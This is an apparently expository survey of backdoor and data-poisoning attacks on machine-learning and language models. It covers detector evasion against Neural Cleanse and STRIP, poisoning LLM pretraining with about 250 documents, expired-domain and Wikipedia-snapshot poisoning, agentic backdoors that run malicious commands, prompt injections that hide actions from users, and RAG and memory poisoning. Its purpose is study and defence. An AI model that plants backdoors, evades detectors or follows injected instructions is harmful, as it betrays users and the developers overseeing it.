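*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a normally trained model that lets a fixed transformation make it misclassify inputs that people still classify correctly. It reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, including those triggered by small patches. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which looks for natural backdoors in models that process program code, describes their similarity to universal perturbations as "superficial".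 But the similarity still causes false alarms in detectors that search for a trigger.

How often a pattern fools a model gives some indication of whether it was planted in training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Its testers optimised small patches on both clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Some patches on the backdoored models reproduced the planted triggers. None of the other patches succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

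### Optimising the input and the model together

Most backdoor attackers choose a trigger first and then train the model to respond to it. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who adjusts both together. For a set of target images x₀ and wrong labels t, the attacker's problem is to

- minimise over θ: the average over the targets of min J(θ, x, t), where the inner minimum is over all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε
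- while changing the model's answers on other images by no more than δ on average

The attacker wants a low loss because t is the wrong label. The problem is an ordinary inference-time attack if δ = 0, since the model can't change, and targeted poisoning if ε = 0, since the image can't change. If every target must receive the same perturbation and label, the result is a backdoor.

Pang and colleagues solved the problem approximately by alternating between two steps. One step improved the image with PGD while the model stayed fixed, and the other retrained the model on its original data plus copies of the current image. The process usually converged within 20 rounds.

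They tested it on four image data sets, including skin lesions and traffic signs, and required 90 per cent confidence in the wrong label. On traffic signs, the attacker moved each target by 5 per cent of the distance that an inference-time attack alone would need. This prevented nearly half of the damage that poisoning alone would do to other images, although that damage was small in absolute terms, a drop in accuracy of only 0.27 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10 per cent of poisoning's usual damage reduced the necessary perturbation by 37 per cent.

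Pang and colleagues explain this trade-off geometrically. To change the class of an unaltered image at a distance h from the class boundary, the poisoned model has to push the boundary out in a bulge of height h, which also changes the class of every other image inside the bulge. If the attacker moves the target a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the bulge needs a height of only (1 − z)h. They treat the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in d dimensions. If the cap is shallow, its volume is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2. With d = 50 and z = 0.05, the volume falls to 0.95^25.5, or 27 per cent, of its original size.

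In this model, the relative saving provably always exceeds the relative cost. But for an image with thousands of pixel values, the formula predicts that a 5 per cent move would remove almost all the damage, not half. The formula also assumes that images are spread evenly through the bulge, which real images aren't. The geometry therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

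Changing both the image and the model also makes the attack stronger than changing either alone. On skin lesions, an image perturbation of 20 per cent of the usual size gave about 25 per cent confidence in the wrong label, and poisoning limited to 20 per cent of its usual damage gave about 40 per cent. Combining the two under the same limits gave more than 80 per cent. Adversarial retraining didn't remove the weakness. On retrained skin lesion models, ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.03 succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, while the jointly optimised attack succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time with a budget of 0.001. However, this attack requires a lot of control, because its second step involves training the model.

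### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detection method, tries to recover the trigger from a finished model. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). If one pattern is far smaller than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor, because a planted trigger is a shortcut into its class.

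The test divides the smallest pattern's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Suppose the patterns for five classes have sizes 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median size is 90, and the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, with a median of 10. The smallest pattern scores 70/(10 × 1.4826), or about 4.7, which is above the usual threshold of 2.

This threshold can produce many false alarms. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 10 clean traffic-sign models as backdoored. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that Neural Cleanse optimises the same loss as a universal perturbation attack, so it can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger for the airplane class looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck in a poor local minimum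 and miss a real patch.

A backdoor attacker can optimise the attack against the detector's measurements. Pang and colleagues optimised both the trigger r and a mask m, which sets the opacity of each trigger pixel, so that an image x becomes (1 − m)x + mr. They penalised large masks, since Neural Cleanse looks for small ones, and trained the model to evade a second detector, STRIP. STRIP blends each input image with a clean one and flags the input if the model's prediction is still confident, because a trigger tends to dominate the blend. On traffic signs, joint optimisation lowered the Neural Cleanse score by more than 2 compared with an earlier attack, and lowered STRIP's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.3. Combining the two detectors helped only slightly.

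Neuron activations can help separate planted triggers from natural ones. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models in one TrojAI round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Its method takes clean images from two classes and finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the images, also swap the model's classifications. If a reconstructed trigger works mainly through the same neurons, it probably reproduces a real difference between the classes. Reese and colleagues report that adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

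Later in the programme, the best detectors made fewer mistakes, but false alarms remained. In the first twelve rounds, at least half the teams' best detectors misjudged between 1 and 14 per cent of the clean models, depending on the round. In some rounds, but not all, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a defence against inference-time attacks may make backdoor detection harder.

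ODSCAN, which scans object-detection models for backdoors, judged 94 per cent of 594 models correctly on average, compared with 61 per cent for older scanners adapted to the task. In its developers' tests, reconstructed versions of planted triggers often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, while adversarial patches could work more than 50 per cent of the time on clean models. A reconstructed trigger's success rate is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than the original trigger's would be, but the inspector doesn't have the original.

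Some backdoors may be impossible to find by inspecting the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet misclassifies any input after a slight change that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Known backdoors are also difficult to remove, and Reese and colleagues say that how to remove one completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem.

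### Backdoors in image–text models

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned samples instead of looking for the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions collected from the web. CLIP places matching pictures and captions close together in feature space and classifies a new picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana".

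Models trained on picture–caption pairs are very easy to poison. In tests with about 2.3 million pairs, adding a patch trigger to roughly 230 pictures (0.01 per cent) created a backdoor that worked every time on a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually need to poison 1 to 10 per cent of the training data.

The small number of poisons also makes them easier to detect. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on the suspect data and compared the pictures' features in random batches of 1,024. At this poison fraction, a batch rarely contains more than one poison, so a poison's nearest neighbours are clean pictures unusually far away. Huang's detector compares each picture's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours.

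The measure of detection is the probability that a random poisoned picture gets a higher score than a random clean one. With ResNet-50, this was at least 97 per cent for all ten attacks tested. With a vision transformer, another type of image encoder, it ranged from 71 to 98 per cent. The attack that was hardest to detect used pictures whose captions already mentioned the target class, but it succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. A trainer can filter the data with ResNet-50 and then train a different encoder on the rest.

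When Huang and colleagues discarded the most suspicious 10 per cent of pairs and retrained the ResNet-50 model, most triggers succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. At a poison fraction of 0.01 per cent, this removes about a thousand clean pairs for every poisoned one, but clean accuracy hardly changed. Many of the discarded pairs were useless, such as notices that an image was no longer available.

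The detector also found a suspicious group of pictures in the original data, which nobody had deliberately poisoned. Pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles appeared 798 times with the same caption. Huang and colleagues used a version of Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger from their own model and from a publicly released CLIP model trained on a larger collection. The reconstructed patterns changed the models' answers to the cake caption on 92 and 99 per cent of ImageNet test pictures. A universal perturbation could also succeed this often, but the repeated pictures and captions make accidental poisoning plausible.

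## Poisoned documents and hostile prompts in language models

A large language model trains on text from the web, which almost anyone can write, and may read more web text while it works. The same hostile page can therefore reach a model during training, if a crawler collects it for the training set, or during use, if an agent (a model that can open pages, send email or run commands) reads it while doing a task for a user.

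In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This stage usually uses much smaller datasets that the developers choose themselves, so pretraining data is the easier target for an outsider.

### The 250-document study

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents a pretraining attack needs (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on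 half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Gibberish is a fairly harmless goal, but Anthropic explains that researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

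Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing at random among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexities of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size.

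"Near-constant" describes the results for 500 documents better than those for 250. With 500, the curves for all four model sizes largely overlap. With 250, the smallest model was the hardest to poison, although it had the least clean data to dilute the poison. The attack took effect later than in the other models, and the final rise of about 240 was roughly half that of the two largest.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in training, not on their share of the data. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples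 needed.

### A fixed number instead of a fixed fraction

Earlier work on pretraining had assumed an attacker who controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models are safer, because their training sets are larger and the attacker must write more. The average poisoned document in the 2025 study had 1,680 tokens, which allows a comparison:

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
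|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, scaling up helps the attacker. The attacker needs no more documents for a larger model, but the developer collects training data from more sources, any of which may contain the poison. The developer then has to find the same 250 documents in a larger dataset.

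In the six-point example, clean data diluted the poison. A rare trigger probably escapes this kind of dilution because clean documents never contain it, so the model learns almost nothing from them about what should follow it. Similarly, clean digits never changed the weight of the corner pixel in BadNets. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset whatever dilution remains. They did not test poison without a trigger, such as a false claim about a well-known person, which competes with everything else in the training data on the subject.

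The study also did not test models above 13 billion parameters or put the pretrained models through realistic post-training. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could simply make that page longer.

### Getting into the training set

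Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to poison training data taken from the web. One works because many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training on the collection has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control over 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60.

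The buyer can't change the captions, but can replace pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues did this to 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection. A CLIP model trained on the altered copy gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60 per cent of the time.

The other attack exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, the copies of the whole encyclopedia that many developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal could edit each one shortly before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edits that 6.5 per cent of English articles were vulnerable to this attack. They expected blocks and rate limits to keep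 a real attacker well below that figure, but even a tiny fraction of those articles would be more than 250.

They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. In one collection, a single domain had both a new owner and different pictures, but the owner was a domain dealer showing advertisements.

The obvious defence against changed pictures is a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if even one byte of the file changes. Six of the collections now publish hashes. But websites often resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons, and those pictures fail the check too. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files exactly. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back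 long enough for editors to correct it.

An attacker who doesn't want to buy domains or time edits can write comments under other people's articles. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments on saved copies of web pages and followed them through a public data-cleaning pipeline:

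- 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section
- 71.9 per cent of the comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page
- 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality

Multiplying these gives 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is possible with automation. But the comparison with the 250-document study overstates what the attacker would achieve. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poisoned text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Advertisements, which also place outsiders' content on many pages, failed completely because their text never reached the extracted version.

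### Whether clean post-training removes the poison

Post-training removes some poisons much better than others. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

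Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command when it saw the trigger. When the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. A rare trigger that the attacker had to plant in text the agent would read worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts even for the largest model. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones in ordinary tests.

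The two results need not conflict. Instruction tuning may well shift a model's general preferences, while training on clean examples without the trigger does not teach it to unlearn the backdoor. But the models were small and the behaviours very different, so neither trend reliably predicts how the largest models would behave.

Hu and colleagues' results also limit what one can conclude from the 2025 study's 250 poisoned documents. Their poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent came to about half a million documents. When they reduced this to 2,500, still ten times the 2025 figure, the success rate of the rare trigger fell from 20 to 1.4 per cent in a single run. Making a model take a harmful action even after post-training evidently requires far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish straight after pretraining.

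### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Adding clean data usually weakens a poison or, as in the 250-document study, makes little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a poison works only after someone adds clean data.

Their main experiment used a language model, Qwen3-8B, with instructions to answer only in German. They had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and kept only replies that contained nothing but numbers. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. (That number lists can pass on a preference for German at all is a separate oddity, known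 as subliminal learning. It requires both copies to start from the same model.)

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every poisoned example asks the student to continue a number list and contains the trigger name Michael, so the poisons alone don't determine whether German is linked to the task or the name. Fine-tuning favours small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up far more of each example. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so they never produce German. If the training data also includes clean lists without Michael, the task can't explain the German, which leaves only the name as the explanation.

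In the formula, P is the number of poisons, N the number of clean examples, and q a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. The share of the trait that the trigger brings out is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisons, L is 3 per cent without clean data. It rises to 63 per cent with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 76 per cent with 100,000. Unrelated clean data (q = 0), in any quantity, leave L at 3 per cent. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the near match with the measured 72 per cent is not evidence for the model. The model's general predictions held up better. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero, and so did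 removing the names.

The effect also appeared in a small MNIST image classifier. The poisons were 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. After training on them and on correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network labelled 9.8 per cent of patched digits from those four classes as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent. The patch worked on digits from 0 to 4 either way, so the clean data helped the backdoor spread to digits with no poisoned examples.

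A developer who fine-tunes a test model on suspicious data and sees nothing wrong can't conclude that the data is safe to mix with the rest. It's unclear how often this matters in practice. The language models tested were small, and the regression model can't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean data. Adding clean data also strengthened the attack only up to a point. Once a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the attack.

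### A sign step with words and with images

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. At inference, FGSM can use the slope of the loss with respect to each number to shift an embedding. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (0.2, 0.9) and that of "dog" is (0.4, 0.7). A sign step with ε = 0.1 might move "cat" to (0.3, 0.8), which is halfway to "dog" and matches no word, so an attacker who can only type text cannot submit it. Text also lacks the small changes that ε allows for pixels, since replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attackers with access to a model's parameters can still use gradients to guide a search for effective wording, one of several automated methods that *On Task, Off Track* (2026) lists.

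Images don't have this problem, because pixel values can change by small amounts. The targeted FGSM step from earlier therefore also works on multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. The target is now the text that the attacker wants the model to write, and the loss is summed over its tokens. Producing a specific text is harder than changing a label from panda to gibbon, so an attacker would probably prefer many small steps, as in PGD, to a single one. The attacker also needs the model's parameters or a good surrogate. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite several studies since 2023 that extend hostile instructions to images and other inputs besides text.

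### Prompt injection

Most attackers need no gradients, because language models follow instructions in plain language. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions that conflict with those of the developer or user, and the model follows the attacker's. The attacker can type them to the model, which is a direct injection, or place them in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, web page or code file, which is an indirect injection. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow.

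Like FGSM, prompt injection does not change the model's parameters θ and takes effect as soon as the model reads the input. But it has no perturbation budget, so the attacker can write whole paragraphs, and the text can be legible as long as the user isn't looking at it.

In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the whole conversation in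 advance, which real attackers usually can't.

An earlier contest shows why indirect injections cause more concern than direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and got them to break their rules over 62,000 times. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. Both rates are higher than the 3.4 per cent for all attempts (62,000 out of 1.8 million), so they can't refer to all attempts and aren't comparable with those from the later competition.

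Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack got through 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be above 99 per cent, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

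Newer models do better on such tests. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. However, results depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an earlier system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, gave an attack success rate of zero in a coding environment but 57.1 per cent within 200 attempts against an agent that operated a graphical interface with safeguards on. *INFUSE* (2026), which put 19 models through 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model more robust.

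A score of zero also doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. In the history of FGSM, networks that resisted one fixed attack fell to the next. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) likewise points out that an injection test with fixed wording doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who revises the wording after each failure. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), groups of AI agents revised injections, shared notes on what they had tried, and found some that worked even on the most robust models.

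### Poisoned databases, memories and chat logs

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the documents in a database that are most relevant to a user's question and adds them to a language model's prompt. An attacker who gets a false document into the database can control the answers to questions on that subject. This resembles data poisoning in that the attacker acts in advance, doesn't know who will ask, and affects many users with one document, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

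Sources differ on how to classify knowledge base poisoning. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list it as a form of indirect prompt injection, which puts it in the deployment stage. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) groups poisoned retrieval memory with poisoned training data and altered model weights because all three persist. Hu and colleagues also discuss attacks on an agent's memory or retrieval database as poisoning after pretraining.

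NIST's choice is more useful to someone who has to repair the damage. Deleting the false document ends a retrieval attack at once, but deleting a poisoned page from a training set does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Retrieval attacks also take effect faster, because a false document can mislead a model that finished training years before anyone wrote the document.

An agent's memory can be poisoned in much the same way. Some agents save notes for later tasks, and a hostile web page may cause one to save a false note. The agent then reads the note as part of its prompt weeks later, when the page may be gone. Under NIST's division of attacks by stage, this is still a deployment-stage attack, because the note changes only the model's input. The operator has to find and delete the note and any others the agent wrote while relying on it.

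A user's hostile message may at first affect only the model's reply to it, but it becomes part of a poisoning attack if the developer later trains a model on the conversation. The same can happen with a spam filter that learns from the mail it sorts.

An attacker can also combine poisoning during training with hostile input after deployment. Anthropic describes an attacker who poisons a model to write gibberish after a trigger, then puts the trigger on a website so that any page the model retrieves from there sets it off. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger also has to be placed in something the model reads. For agents, they recommend checking each command before it runs and limiting what the agent may do. These measures work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, and they would also stop the same command if it came from an ordinary prompt injection.

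### The campaigns of 2026

In 2026, several groups tried to damage AI systems with false or faulty text. Poison Fountain, which started in January, asks website owners to hide links to an endless supply of bad training data, mainly code with errors. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The Reddit forum r/poison had gained 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026).

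The visible successes of poisoning are in search. AdNews reports that poisoners got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski (2026) writes in *AI poisoning* that, as late as February, Google's AI Overviews described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Both products summarize pages that a search has just found, so a false page can change the answer as soon as the search engine lists it. These cases are much closer to a poisoned retrieval database than to poisoned training data, and they don't show that any model learned the false claim.

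To show an effect on training, someone would have to ask a model about the claim with search switched off, then ask an earlier model trained on data from before the campaign. If only the newer model repeats the claim, training is the likely cause. None of these reports describes such a test, and the effect of Poison Fountain on any model remains unknown.

Poison Fountain attacks without a trigger, so the 250-document result doesn't apply to it, and its faulty code has to compete with all the working code in a training set. A false report of a president's death faces the same problem, but a claim about an invented cat doesn't, because no other documents contradict it. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of false claims survived such rewriting, while gibberish mostly did not.
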